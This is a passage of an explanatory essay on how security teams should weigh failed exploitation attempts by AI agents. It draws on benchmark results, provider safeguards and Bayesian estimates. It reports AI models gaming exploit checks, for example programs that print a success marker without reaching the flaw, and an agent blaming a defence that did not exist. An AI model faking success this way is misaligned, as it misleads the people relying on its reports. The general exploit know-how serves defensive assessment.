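This matters for any team that uses a commercial model through an ordinary account. Providers have tightened their controls as models have become better at attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.4, released in March, as the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for "High" capability in cybersecurity. In April, OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-5.5 with its strongest set of safeguards to date, which it says is meant to preserve legitimate uses.

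OpenAI offers more to defenders it has vetted. It illustrates the difference with replies to a request about React2Shell, a critical flaw in the web software React. At one level of access, the model offers to identify the affected packages, help with updates and draft a plan for checking the team's own systems without an exploit. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for security work, writes the attack and uses it to compromise a local test service. According to The Decoder, OpenAI restricts GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted defenders, and its earlier preview version mostly aimed to cut unnecessary refusals.

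The first reply is still useful for checking a configuration, but a version check is not an attempt at exploitation, so a team can't record it as a failed exploit.

A team without vetted access could run an open model itself, without a provider's filter. The scores of the four open models on CVE-Bench suggest that the team would miss most exploitable web flaws, at least with the scaffolds that Fan and colleagues tried. Attackers can use the same open models, and those with skills of their own don't need a provider's permission. So a failure with a filtered model doesn't show whether any of these attackers would fail.

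Whichever model the team uses, its records need to distinguish failed attempts that ran to completion from those that ended in a refusal, a block or an early verdict, because only the completed ones count as evidence that the flaw is not exploitable.

### Budget and choice of model

Running out of budget was rare among AXE's failures but is common with stronger models. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 was still working at the two-hour limit on 36% of the flaws, and Mythos Preview on 24%. Wang and colleagues also ran Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 with a six-hour limit. Opus 4.6 found about 15 exploits in the first 30 minutes and almost none after that. Mythos Preview was still finding exploits well after the second hour, with no clear sign of levelling off.

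More time can therefore help one model but not another. If Opus 4.6 has failed after half an hour, a team learns almost nothing more from its failure after six hours. But if Mythos Preview has failed after two hours, it might still produce an exploit in the next four.

A different model can also succeed where the strongest one has failed. In the two-hour runs, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exploited 91 of the same flaws, but GPT-5.5 exploited another 29 that Mythos Preview missed, and the weaker models exploited 4 that neither of the two managed. Counting the six-hour runs, the models together exploited 239 flaws, 82 more than the best model did in its standard run. Mythos Preview itself exploited some of those 82 when it had more time. Wang and colleagues suggest running several agents and combining their results, which would cost more but would catch flaws that a single model tends to miss.

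Besides the single attempt per flaw, Wang and colleagues give other reasons why even their best results may understate what the models can do. They used one set of instructions, which might suit some models better than others, and provided no tools made for exploitation. (Mythos Preview had an additional instruction file.) Judging by later scores, such choices may matter a lot. Wang and colleagues counted 120 successes for GPT-5.5, or 13.4% of the set, while Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* gives the same model 25.95% and GPT-5.5-Cyber 39.5%. The difference could come from a larger budget or from a looser definition of success, since counting exploits of unintended flaws would raise the original figure to 23.4%. Anyone using either number as GPT-5.5's sensitivity would first need to find out what caused the difference.

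In March 2026, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reported experiments across many tasks with budgets measured in tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. AISI worked with Irregular, a company that tests the security capabilities of AI models. Until late 2025, larger budgets had rarely changed results, because models lost track of their work or could not recover from mistakes. Newer models could benefit from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allow. They solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so improvements on hard tasks quickly become expensive.

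AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes a model's capability as a curve of score against budget. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the score is only a lower bound. AISI also found that the tokens needed for a task grow roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would need. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week's work. For comparison, AXE used about 1.4 million tokens per finding on Letta.

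A fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. In one AISI exercise, an attack on a simulated network that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with a budget below 30 million tokens. An automated run with a small token budget is therefore least informative about flaws that take a long chain of steps to exploit. Those flaws are not necessarily less serious, since the chain may end in complete control of the machine.

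A larger budget adds a modest cost for a single finding. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, a run cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At that average, testing a backlog of 100,000 findings would cost a million dollars, before any repeat runs. Irregular proposes choosing a limit by calculating the cost per success, which is the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that worked. This cost is high when the budget is too small for anything to succeed, falls as successes appear, and rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that would fail anyway. A defender can sensibly stop spending where the cost per success is lowest, but an attacker who badly wants one particular target may spend more.

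These results should be applied to exploitation with some caution. AISI's sample was large enough to show the effect but too small to estimate success rates precisely, and AISI could not fully separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's. The effect was also stronger on tasks where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit. More tokens did not help on a set of healthcare questions. An attacker probing permissions often gets little such feedback, so extra budget may help less with permission flaws than with a memory error that produces a crash. Opus 4.6's flat curve in ExploitGym also shows that a newer model does not always use the time it is given.

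Limits help evaluators compare models. AISI usually caps its cyber tests at 2.5 million tokens and uses a simple scaffold, which it acknowledges artificially lowers success rates. Without the cap, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate how long a task each model can handle. But results obtained under the cap don't show what a model can do for an attacker with money to spend.

A token limit also doesn't represent the same amount of effort for every model. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of flaws in V8, while using about a third of the output tokens. Differences between models can be abrupt. In runs that the benchmark's creators verified, Anthropic found that every language model could trigger the flaws, but only models from Claude Opus 4.6 onwards made any progress towards primitives. A team using an older model would have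 seen every flaw cause a crash but would have failed to exploit any of them.

The newest models have widened the range again. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in attacks on current off-the-shelf software and hardware, success on the easy tasks rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra, and on the medium tasks from 15% to 30%. Nearly half of the easy tasks were therefore targets that Astra could attack successfully and Sol could not, though chance may explain some of the difference. OpenAI was concerned that models might have seen older vulnerabilities before, so it built its own test from flaws of June to August 2026. OpenAI, which developed both models, says that Astra achieved code execution far more often than Sol on this test, with far fewer output tokens.

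### Tests that never reach the flaw

Some attempts fail, regardless of the model's skill, because the test was broken before the attack began. *FORGE* (2026) describes a system that builds an application containing a given published vulnerability, deploys it, and attacks it. The system could not build and deploy the application for 179 of 603 vulnerabilities (29.7%). This failure rate varied widely by programming language: 74% for Rust, 45% for TypeScript, 39% for Ruby, 6% for PHP and 5% for C#. A pipeline that recorded these failures as "no exploit found" would make vulnerabilities in Rust programs look less exploitable than those in PHP programs.

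Where the application did run, FORGE graded the outcome. It triggered the flaw without exploiting it in 81 of the 424 working applications, exploited it in 295, and compromised the system completely in 33. If the oracle had accepted only complete compromise, it would have recorded 391 failures, most of them on flaws that FORGE had exploited to some degree. AXE's oracle could also reject a genuine attack, because it checks for a particular file. Sajadi and colleagues give the example of a path traversal that lets an attacker write files only under certain names or in certain places.

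An attempt can also fail because the team used a public exploit that does not work. React published its warning about React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182) on 3 December 2025. The flaw has the maximum severity score of 10 and lets an attacker run code without logging in. It was clearly exploitable, since several separate campaigns attacked it within 24 hours. Yet *CVE-2025-55182*, by the security company Trend Micro, reports that most of the roughly 145 public programs it examined that were offered as proof-of-concept exploits did not trigger the flaw.

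Popularity helps somewhat in choosing between exploits. VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploits, counted 128 public repositories of React2Shell exploits on GitHub. Of these, 72 had no stars, which users give to show interest, and only a handful had attracted much attention. If a defender ran one of the others and it failed, the most likely reason was that the exploit itself was faulty.

Fake scanners are worse, since they can report that a system is not vulnerable when it is. Trend Micro warns that some also steal passwords or send the list of targets to the attacker. Its researchers published a short list of programs they had checked, and they advise teams to consult it before running any scanner for the flaw.

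A team can also check a borrowed exploit by first running it in an isolated environment against a copy of the software known to be vulnerable. Scientists call this a positive control. If the exploit fails there too, its failure against the real system is not evidence that the system is safe. GPT-5.5-Cyber's attack on the local test service was a check of this kind. The control also exposes filters, broken deployments and oracles that miss a real attack, because each makes the test fail where it should succeed.

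## How much one failure should change the estimate

Suppose a team has confirmed that the exploit works on the vulnerable copy and that no filter interfered, but the agent used its full budget on the real system without success. The flaw is now less likely to be exploitable, and the team can work out how much less likely, much as a doctor revises the probability of a disease after a negative test.

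If 50 of 100 findings are exploitable and a tool exploits 30% of those 50, it succeeds on 15 findings and fails on 85. The failures are the 50 unexploitable findings and 35 exploitable ones that the tool missed, so a finding on which it failed still has a 41% chance of being exploitable (35 out of 85). A tool that exploits 90% of the exploitable findings fails on 55, of which 5 are exploitable, so the chance drops to 9%. A tool that never exploits anything fails on all 100, and the chance stays at 50%.

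In general, let *p* be the probability that the flaw is exploitable before the attempt, which statisticians call the prior, and let *s* be the tool's sensitivity. If the tool never reports success on a flaw that isn't exploitable, then:

probability after a failure = *p*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *ps*)

The numerator is the chance that the flaw is exploitable and the tool misses it. The denominator is the chance that the tool fails for any reason.

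| Probability before the attempt | After a failure, *s* = 0.3 | *s* = 0.6 | *s* = 0.9 | *s* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 4% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 41% | 29% | 9% | 1% |
| 90% | 86% | 78% | 47% | 8% |

A failure multiplies the odds that the flaw is exploitable by 1 − *s*, the share of exploitable flaws that the tool misses. The result depends heavily on the prior probability. Dullien's view that non-exploitability is the exception for memory corruption suggests a high prior for such flaws. If the prior is 90%, a failure by a tool that exploits nine in ten exploitable flaws lowers the probability only to about 47%.

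*p* and *s* must refer to the same attacker, so that "exploitable" means the same thing throughout. A tool's success rate will usually be lower on flaws that only an expert could exploit than on flaws that a beginner could.

Teams rarely know *p*, but they can estimate it from a tool's record, because the share of findings the tool exploits should be roughly *p* times *s*. If a tool with a sensitivity of 30% exploits 12 of 100 findings, about 40 were probably exploitable. About 28 of those are among the 88 failures, so each failed finding has about a 32% chance of being exploitable.

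### Slight evidence and severe tests

Elliott Sober's *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (2009) argues that failing to find evidence of something counts against its existence when that evidence would be more likely to turn up if the thing existed. The bigger the difference in likelihood, the more the failure counts. For example, failing to find a fossil of a supposed intermediate species is only slight evidence that the species never existed, because few animals leave fossils. By the same reasoning, when any tool with a sensitivity above zero fails to exploit a flaw, that is some evidence that the flaw is not exploitable, but almost none if the tool exploits only 3% of exploitable flaws.

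The philosopher Deborah Mayo sets a stricter standard in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018). For her, passing a test supports a claim only if the test would probably have shown the claim to be false if it were false. By that standard, a failed attempt by a tool with a sensitivity of 30% does not support "not exploitable", because the tool would usually fail even if the vulnerability were exploitable.

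The difference matters most when the prior is low. Suppose a team thinks a finding has a 10% chance of being exploitable, and a tool with a sensitivity of 30% fails to exploit it. The chance falls to 7%, which the team may consider low enough to close the finding. But the team was already 90% confident that the finding was not exploitable, and the failure raised that to only 93%. If the ticket then reads "closed after failed exploitation", the next reader will think the conclusion came from the test, when it came mostly from the team's prior opinion. Sober's slight evidence is enough to lower a finding's priority, but closing it requires a severe test.

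### When a reported success is false

The formula assumes that the tool never claims a false success. Gezgin, Das and colleagues (2026) found in *I Can't Believe It's Not a Valid Exploit* that this assumption can fail badly. They had three AI models write Java programs to exploit 20 publicly known flaws. Their automatic check accepted a program if it ran to the end and printed a success marker. In some runs, the model also received a suspected path through the code, and the program had to reach the end of that path.

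The researchers then compared the code that each accepted program executed with the known location of the flaw. Of 338 runs, 116 passed the automatic check, but only 65 of those reached the vulnerable code, so 44% of the successes were false. The later version, *PoC-Gym*, adds that the 65 covered 12 of the 20 flaws. The 44% is easier to rely on than the 71.5% invalid share that the first version reports from manual inspection, because the first version's abstract describes that figure as a share of successful and failed programs together, while its main text describes it as a share of the successful ones.

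Some programs produced the expected result themselves, without using the flaw. Others attacked their own copy of the library's faulty code. One printed a success message even when its own test had failed.

False successes make a tool look more sensitive than it is. In the runs without a suggested path, 87% of the programs passed the automatic check, but only 37% reached the flaw. A team that took 87% as the sensitivity would lower an estimate of 50% to 12% after a failure. With 37%, the estimate would fall only to 39%. Even 37% may be too high, since a program can reach vulnerable code without exploiting it.

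If the check also accepts attempts on unexploitable flaws at a rate *f*, a failure multiplies the odds by (1 − *s*)/(1 − *f*). When *f* equals *s*, the tool reports success equally often on both kinds of flaw, so a failure leaves the odds unchanged. Gezgin and colleagues could not measure *f* because all 20 flaws they tested were real. A team can measure it by running the tool on the patched version of the software, where every reported success is false. *BountyBench* (2025) counts an exploit only if it works on the vulnerable version and fails on the patched one.

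Other checks have done much better. In *MOSAIC-Bench* (2026), the researchers reran 100 attacks that their automatic check had reported as successful, each by hand on a fresh installation, and confirmed all 100. *SmartPoC* (2025) tests reports of flaws in smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), and experts who reviewed its exploits upheld more than 98% of its confirmations. The assumption seems reasonable when the check observes an effect on the target itself, but poor when the check relies on the attacking program's own report of success.

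An observed effect doesn't show which flaw caused it. *Ulysses* (2026), a system that writes exploits for web applications, counts an attack as successful only if it has an effect, but this check would also accept a different flaw with the same effect. When the system tests a particular reported flaw, it therefore also compares the request with the flaw's known entry point, type of injection and login requirement. According to *Antiproof* (2026), a test harness can also trigger a flaw with privileges that no attacker has, or without the deployed system's defences.

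*PoCGen* (2025) describes a tool that generates exploits for JavaScript packages. It reports that the tool's check has no false negatives by definition, because an exploit that doesn't trigger the expected event counts as unable to exploit the vulnerability. That may be a fair way to judge one exploit. But if the same definition were applied to the vulnerability itself, every failure of the tool would count as proof that the vulnerability can't be exploited, which would hide any exploitable ones the tool missed.

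### Running the same tool again

When a tool fails, the easiest response is to run it again. AXE exploited 25% of the flaws in CVE-Bench in one attempt. If every attempt had an independent 25% chance of success on each flaw, five attempts would exploit 76% of them (1 − 0.75^5), but AXE exploited only 30%.

Sajadi and colleagues call the five attempts independent runs when they report this result, but define the budget as five rounds of planning and attacking. If the attempts were rounds, the agent could learn from each failure before trying again, which would make the small gain more surprising.

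The 25% success rate is an average over very different flaws. The two scores fit a simple model in which AXE exploits 30% of the flaws in five attempts out of six and never exploits the other 70%. Under this model, one failure lowers a 50% estimate that a flaw is exploitable to 43%, five failures lower it to 41%, and further failures barely change it. If the attempts were independent, five failures would lower it to 19%. Real flaws won't divide so neatly, but a team that treats repeated attempts as independent will become far too confident that a flaw is not exploitable.

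Fan and colleagues saw the same pattern when going from 4 runs to 16 added only 1.4 percentage points. *POMA* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found it within single runs. The paper compared successive versions of attacks by four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, on hacking competition challenges. Of 447 revisions, 34 (7.6%) made progress that the target's behaviour confirmed, 380 (85.0%) made none, and 32 (7.2%) set the attack back.

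Under the statistical "rule of three", if an event has not occurred in *n* independent trials, its chance per trial is probably below 3/*n*, because at that rate there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing none. In the MOSAIC-Bench audit, none of the 100 successes was false, which suggests a rate of false successes below about 3%, at least for the five common types of weakness the researchers sampled from.

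The rule also works for fresh runs of one tool on one flaw. If 30 runs fail, the tool's success rate on that flaw is probably below 10%. With five failures, the rule is too crude, and the exact calculation gives an upper limit of 45%. These limits apply to the next run of the same tool with the same settings. They don't limit the chance that the flaw is exploitable, because every run may share a misunderstanding that another attacker wouldn't have. The rule doesn't apply to successive rounds within one run, since each round depends on the ones before it.

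### Trying a different tool

Trying a different tool is usually more informative than rerunning the first, because it may not make the same mistakes. The more exploitable flaws it would catch that the first tool missed, the more its failure should lower the estimate. If the first tool's failure has lowered the estimate from 50% to 41%, and the second tool would catch 30% of the exploitable flaws the first missed, a failure by the second lowers it to 33%.

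Once one tool has failed, another tool's overall sensitivity can be a poor guide to how much its failure should change the estimate. The single-agent version of AXE exploited 17.5% of the flaws in CVE-Bench, but the full version exploited all of those too. If the full version has already failed on a flaw, a failure by the single-agent version adds no evidence. In ExploitGym, by contrast, the models together exploited 82 more flaws than the best of them did in its standard run.

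Tools can also share a weakness. The security company Hacktron inadvertently tested this in *php2shell*, giving five models a working exploit for two critical flaws in the programming language PHP. Each had to adapt it to an isolated copy of MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia. Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about three and a half hours and GPT-5.6 Sol in just over six. The three open models failed. After more than 20 hours, GLM 5.3 could run code on a local copy but not on the remote target. Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never completed the first step.

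A team with only the open models might have counted three independent failures. If each model had a sensitivity of 30%, the formula would lower an estimate of 50% to 26%, although the flaw was exploitable and two stronger models proved it the same way. A single task can't establish how often open models fail together, but this result is a good reason to choose a second tool that is from a different family and preferably stronger.

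### Measuring a tool's sensitivity

Teams usually measure a tool's sensitivity by running it on flaws that somebody has already exploited, because on other flaws they can't tell a miss from a correct negative.

The size of the reference set limits how precisely the team can estimate a tool's success rate. AXE's 12 successes out of 40 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 18% to 45%. For a tool with a rate this low, the uncertainty matters little, because a failure lowers an estimate of 50% to between 35% and 45%. It matters much more for strong tools. A tool that exploits all 20 flaws in a reference set might still miss up to 14% of similar flaws, in which case its failure would lower the same 50% estimate to 12%. To show that a tool misses fewer than 1%, the team would need to test it on about 300 exploitable flaws without a single miss.

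Flaws enter the reference set only after somebody has exploited them, and a larger set won't fix that. The hardest flaws stay out, so the set contains too many easy ones and the tool looks better than it is. Sober discusses a similar case, borrowed from the astronomer Arthur Eddington, in which a net's holes are too large to hold small fish, so a catch without any is no evidence about whether the lake contains them.

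The flaws that people have exploited also tend to be public, and a model may have seen descriptions of them in training. Benchmarks also often give the tool more help than a defender could. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* reports that on EVMbench, a test of flaws in smart contracts by OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm, agents exploited 63% of the flaws without being told where they were and 96% when told. A sensitivity measured when the tool is given exact locations won't hold when it is given a vague scanner report.

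Changing only the scaffold can change a tool's sensitivity. Zhang and colleagues report that the model GLM-5.1 scored 84.0% with one scaffold and 68.7% with another. Sensitivity may also vary between projects, but AXE's successes on Letta are weak evidence of this because three of the four involved the same vulnerability.

A team can reduce these problems by choosing recent flaws of the same type as its own findings and giving the tool only the information it will have in practice. The team should still treat the measured sensitivity as an upper bound.

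### ExploitBench

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) provides the most detailed public measurement for a difficult target. It tested nine models on 41 V8 flaws reported in 2024 or later. For each flaw, the model received a short description, the patch, the source code and debugging tools, but no working example. Unlike the main ExploitGym test, *ExploitBench* left V8's protections on, including address randomisation and the heap sandbox.

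Each model had three separate runs per flaw, with up to 300 turns in each. A turn is one round of thinking and one use of a tool. Lee and Brumley limited turns rather than time or money because providers differ in speed and price for reasons unrelated to a model's ability. A result counted if any of the three runs achieved it.

The study graded 16 capabilities in five tiers: running the faulty code, triggering the flaw, gaining primitives that work inside the heap sandbox, gaining primitives that work outside it, and taking control of what the program executes. The checks for primitives used random values that a model could not obtain without the primitive. An attack also had to work in three rounds with different memory layouts. This rule denied credit to 429 submitted programs that contained a fixed memory address. It also denies credit to exploits that work only some of the time, which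 a patient attacker might still use.

The table counts flaws, out of 41, in the main test.

| Model | Ran the faulty code | Triggered the flaw | Primitives inside the sandbox | Primitives outside it | Code execution | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $204 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28 |
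| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | $30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 | $35 |
| GLM 5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 | $6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $5 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 40 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $1 |

Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, achieved code execution on 18 of the 41 flaws, and the eight public models achieved it on none. If all 41 are exploitable, Mythos Preview's sensitivity was 44%, and a failure would lower an estimate of 50% to 36%. If the reference set contained only flaws that some model had exploited in this test, Mythos Preview's sensitivity would be 100%, because no other model succeeded on any flaw. Nobody knows how many of the other 23 are exploitable, so its true sensitivity could be anywhere from 44% to 100%.

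Assuming that most of the 41 flaws are exploitable, the rule of three puts each public model's sensitivity on flaws like these at no more than about 7%. In spring 2026, a public model's failure to achieve code execution in V8 under these conditions would have lowered a 50% estimate that a flaw was exploitable by at most two percentage points, to 48%.

#### Coaching and the vendor's tool

Lee and Brumley repeated the test with automatic coaching. A program prompted the model if it had gone 50 turns without submitting anything, had used 75% of its turns, or tried to stop early. With coaching, GPT-5.5 gained primitives inside the sandbox on 22 flaws instead of 13, and Kimi K2.6 on 3 instead of 0. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so on 8 instead of 16, partly because technical failures that ended runs early became about three times as common. Mythos Preview gained primitives outside the sandbox on 27 flaws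 instead of 21, but achieved code execution on 16 instead of 18.

The researchers also ran GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool. It achieved code execution on one flaw, at turn 165 and for $17.80, and gained primitives inside the sandbox on 20 flaws. The average run cost $10, compared with $51 in the main test. The scaffold therefore greatly affected how far GPT-5.5 got but had little effect on whether it achieved code execution. A team that improves its prompts may see many more crashes and primitives without becoming much better at telling exploitable flaws from harmless ones.

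Some of these counts are uncertain. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* reports that the public leaderboard listed Mythos Preview as reaching the top tier on 21 flaws in the coached runs and GPT-5.5 on two, while the paper gives 16 for Mythos Preview. Accounts of Anthropic's role also differ. Lee and Brumley write that Anthropic supplied credits and had no involvement in the measurements, but Anthropic reports that it ran all the Claude models itself and passed the results and transcripts to the benchmark's creators, who verified them.

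#### The type of flaw

The public models' results depended heavily on the type of flaw. The models got furthest on flaws in which V8 confuses the types of WebAssembly values, similar to the Firefox flaw described at the beginning. Lee and Brumley explain that these flaws involve a small set of rules and code that sits close together, so a model with the patch can reason about them from start to finish. Flaws in V8's compilers require reasoning about several stages of optimisation and their timing. They also rarely cause crashes, because the compiler's mistake is to produce the wrong code.

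A failure by a public model was therefore less informative on a compiler flaw than on a WebAssembly flaw, and an average over both types would hide this difference. Mythos Preview's successes were more evenly spread and included six WebAssembly flaws, three compiler flaws and nine flaws from an older group.

In Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits* (2026), Brumley himself warns against applying the results to other targets, such as web applications. The scores are also out of date. LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, lists a self-reported, unverified score of 78% for the later Claude Fable 5, though its description doesn't make clear whether that score means code execution.

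#### Repeats and budget

Repeated runs were more useful here than with AXE. Mythos Preview typically succeeded in two of its three runs on the 18 flaws it exploited, so a team that ran it once would have missed some of them. Three runs would usually miss a flaw that it can exploit in, say, one run out of ten, so the 18 leave out most flaws of that kind.

Lee and Brumley doubt that more turns would have helped the public models much. The runs that stalled had widely varying amounts of budget left and did not cluster at the 300-turn limit. This is reasonable evidence that they did not stall simply for lack of turns, but Lee and Brumley did not test longer runs.

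### Partial progress

Recording each result only as "exploited" or "not exploited" discards most of what ExploitBench measured. Mythos Preview gained verified primitives on 17 flaws without achieving code execution, and it could not even trigger another 4. Both groups count as failures, but the 17 should worry a defender far more.

The formula also works for partial results. The team replaces the tool's failure rate on exploitable flaws with two rates, which are how often the tool gets exactly as far as it did on exploitable flaws and how often it does so on harmless ones. The figures in this table are invented and describe a tool with a sensitivity of 30%.

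| Result of the run | If the flaw is exploitable | If it is not | Probability afterwards, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working exploit | 30% | 0% | 100% |
| Primitives, then a stall | 30% | 5% | 86% |
| No progress | 40% | 95% | 30% |

If the team recorded only that the run failed, it would estimate 41% in both of the last two cases. With the fuller record, a run that gains primitives and then stalls raises the estimate from 50% to 86%, so this failure is evidence *for* exploitability. The real numbers are unknown because nobody has run these tools on a large set of flaws known to be harmless. The estimate should still rise in most cases, since primitives are harder to gain from a harmless flaw than from an exploitable one.

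ExploitBench also provides some evidence about what a stall means. The next table gives the share of flaws on which a model that completed one step also completed the next. It combines the results of the eight public models and assumes that each step requires the previous one.

| Step | Mythos Preview | Eight public models |
|---|---|---|
| From running the faulty code to triggering the flaw | 37 of 41 (90%) | 135 of 322 (42%) |
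| From triggering to primitives inside the sandbox | 35 of 37 (95%) | 54 of 135 (40%) |
| From there to primitives outside the sandbox | 21 of 35 (60%) | 2 of 54 (4%) |
| From there to code execution | 18 of 21 (86%) | 0 of 2 |

Lee and Brumley put Mythos Preview's sandbox escape rate at about 100%, but they count only the 21 flaws on which it escaped. The rate is 60% across all 35 flaws on which it had primitives inside the sandbox.

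Public models that obtained primitives inside the sandbox got no further 96% of the time, so a team learns almost nothing about a flaw when one of them stops at that point. Obtaining the primitives is informative, because Mythos Preview went on to code execution on about half of the flaws where it had them.

GPT-5.5 failed this way on CVE-2024-2887, a V8 flaw. In the main test, it gained the ability to read and write memory outside the sandbox, to redirect the program, and to do everything else on the list except execute code. Anyone who recorded only the final result would have written "not exploited". GPT-5.5 finished the exploit in Codex, and Mythos Preview finished it in all three of its runs.

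Dullien's warning about expert judgement also applies to stalled attacks. Lee, who has reported more than 20 browser vulnerabilities, read Mythos Preview's transcripts and found that the model had completed an attack that he and the flaw's original exploit writer had considered too complex to carry out reliably. When a failed run produces verified primitives, an expert's opinion that the rest of the attack is impractical should not be enough to discount them.

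An agent's progress counts only if something outside the agent confirms it. In POMA, Zhang and colleagues recorded the furthest point that the target's behaviour confirmed in each of 157 runs. In 114 runs (72.6%), the model sent its input but nothing confirmed that it affected the target. Another 32 runs (20.4%) produced output that looked like leaked memory addresses, which the model had not verified. Eight runs got no further than connecting, two failed because of the test environment, and one captured the flag, the secret text that proves success.

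The 32 runs are hard to classify because their output may contain real addresses, which would be a useful primitive, or may be meaningless. A person could settle this by checking whether each value matches the target's memory, which takes much less work than finishing the exploit. Until someone does, these runs should neither raise the estimate nor count as clean failures.

A failed run can also contain a correct plan. Zhang and colleagues graded each stage of Claude Sonnet 5's work separately. Its attack strategy passed on 17 of 55 challenges and its implementation on none. A reviewer who reads the strategy may recognise a workable attack that the model failed to implement. However, the study used a deliberately minimal scaffold, so a fully equipped agent might turn more of these plans into exploits.

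They also asked the models to reproduce ten flaws in real software, giving them the description, crash log and patch for each. No attempt fully succeeded. In one, the two versions of the program behaved differently, but the crash was not the right one. Four others caused unrelated crashes, and one acted on the wrong part of the program. In the remaining four, the program rejected the input as badly formed before it reached the vulnerable code, so these attempts never tested the flaw and should leave the estimate unchanged.

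## When a mitigation is what stopped the attempt

In some failed runs, the agent triggers the flaw and begins to build an attack, but a defence stops it. Among failed attempts, these give the strongest reason to downgrade a finding, because the explanation concerns the system under attack, and someone can check it without knowing how capable the agent was.

The explanation that a defence stopped the exploit may be wrong, as when AXE attributed a failure to a sandbox that did not exist. A team can test it by running the same tool on two copies of the software, one with the defence switched off. If the exploit works only on the unprotected copy, the defence probably stopped it on the other. That result also confirms that the flaw is exploitable, so the safety of the real system depends entirely on the defence. If the exploit fails on both copies, the team has no evidence that the defence did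 anything.

### Hard barriers and friction

Carlini and colleagues distinguish defences that impose hard barriers from those that work mostly by making exploitation tedious. They expect the second kind to lose much of its value, because language models running at large scale get through tedious steps quickly.

A hard barrier removes something the attacker needs, such as a vulnerable feature that the developers left out of the build or a permission that the administrator withheld. For example, Carlini and colleagues describe two exploits for old Linux kernel flaws that work only if the attacker has a network-management permission that most hardened machines disable. On those machines, the settings already rule out these exploits, so a failed attempt adds little. An attempt is still worth making because it may reveal that the barrier is missing, as one did with FreeBSD's canary.

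Some hard barriers depend on other code to enforce them, and that code can have gaps. V8's heap sandbox replaces the memory addresses stored in JavaScript objects with positions in a table, so an attacker who corrupts an object can't make it point to arbitrary memory. Wang and colleagues' test cases include flaws in this sandbox. Carlini and colleagues also describe a Linux check that kills a process when it tries to copy data out of the parts of kernel memory that attackers most want to read. Mythos Preview worked out which parts the check doesn't cover and built the rest of its exploit from those. A weaker agent might have stopped at the check and reported that it had blocked the attack.

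A mitigation that only adds friction leaves the attack possible but makes it depend on luck, work or information. Suppose an exploit works only if the attacker guesses which of 16 positions the program's data occupies, and the program restarts at a new random position after every crash. One attempt has about a 6% chance of success, but 50 attempts have a 96% chance of at least one success. A single failure is therefore very weak evidence that the vulnerability is not exploitable. An automatic check that required the exploit to work three times in a row, with one guess each time, would accept it about once in 4,096 tries.

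The consequences of a wrong guess depend on the target. In ExploitGym, an agent could reset the target to a clean state at any time, while the owner of a real server may notice repeated crashes. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that real attackers may get only one attempt, which is why reliable exploits matter so much to them. Randomisation protects a system better if a crash raises an alarm than if the system restarts without alerting anyone.

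The same canary can block an attack or only slow it down. A canary with seven random bytes has about 72 quadrillion possible values, but an attacker who can confirm one byte at a time needs at most 1,792 guesses. In *CyberBinGym*, Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the compiled vulnerable and patched versions of real programs, without source code. Codex, running GPT-5.6, exploited a stack overflow in one program, but failed at the canary when the researchers rebuilt the program with standard defences. The agent reported that the program created a new canary for each connection, so a correct guess for one byte did not carry over to the next attempt. It also reported that it had found no leak and that the overflow could not damage anything useful before reaching the canary.

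This failure is more informative than most because the agent named the defence and explained why it couldn't get around it, and a person can check each statement against the program. The conclusion would no longer hold if someone found a way to read the canary.

Carlini and colleagues class the randomisation of kernel addresses as a hard barrier. This is reasonable when each wrong guess crashes the machine, because an attacker can't find the address by repeated guessing. But an attacker who learns one address from another source can often work out the rest, and the researchers mention a case in which the Linux kernel deliberately reveals one of its addresses to ordinary programs. When deciding whether to downgrade a finding, it is safer to treat randomisation as a defence that holds only until an address leaks.

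They also count the rule that memory may be writable or executable, but never both, as a hard barrier. The rule prevents attackers from running code they have written into memory, but not from reusing code that is already there. Both exploits that survived Wijayadi and colleagues' hardened builds reused existing code.

### The same defences against different models

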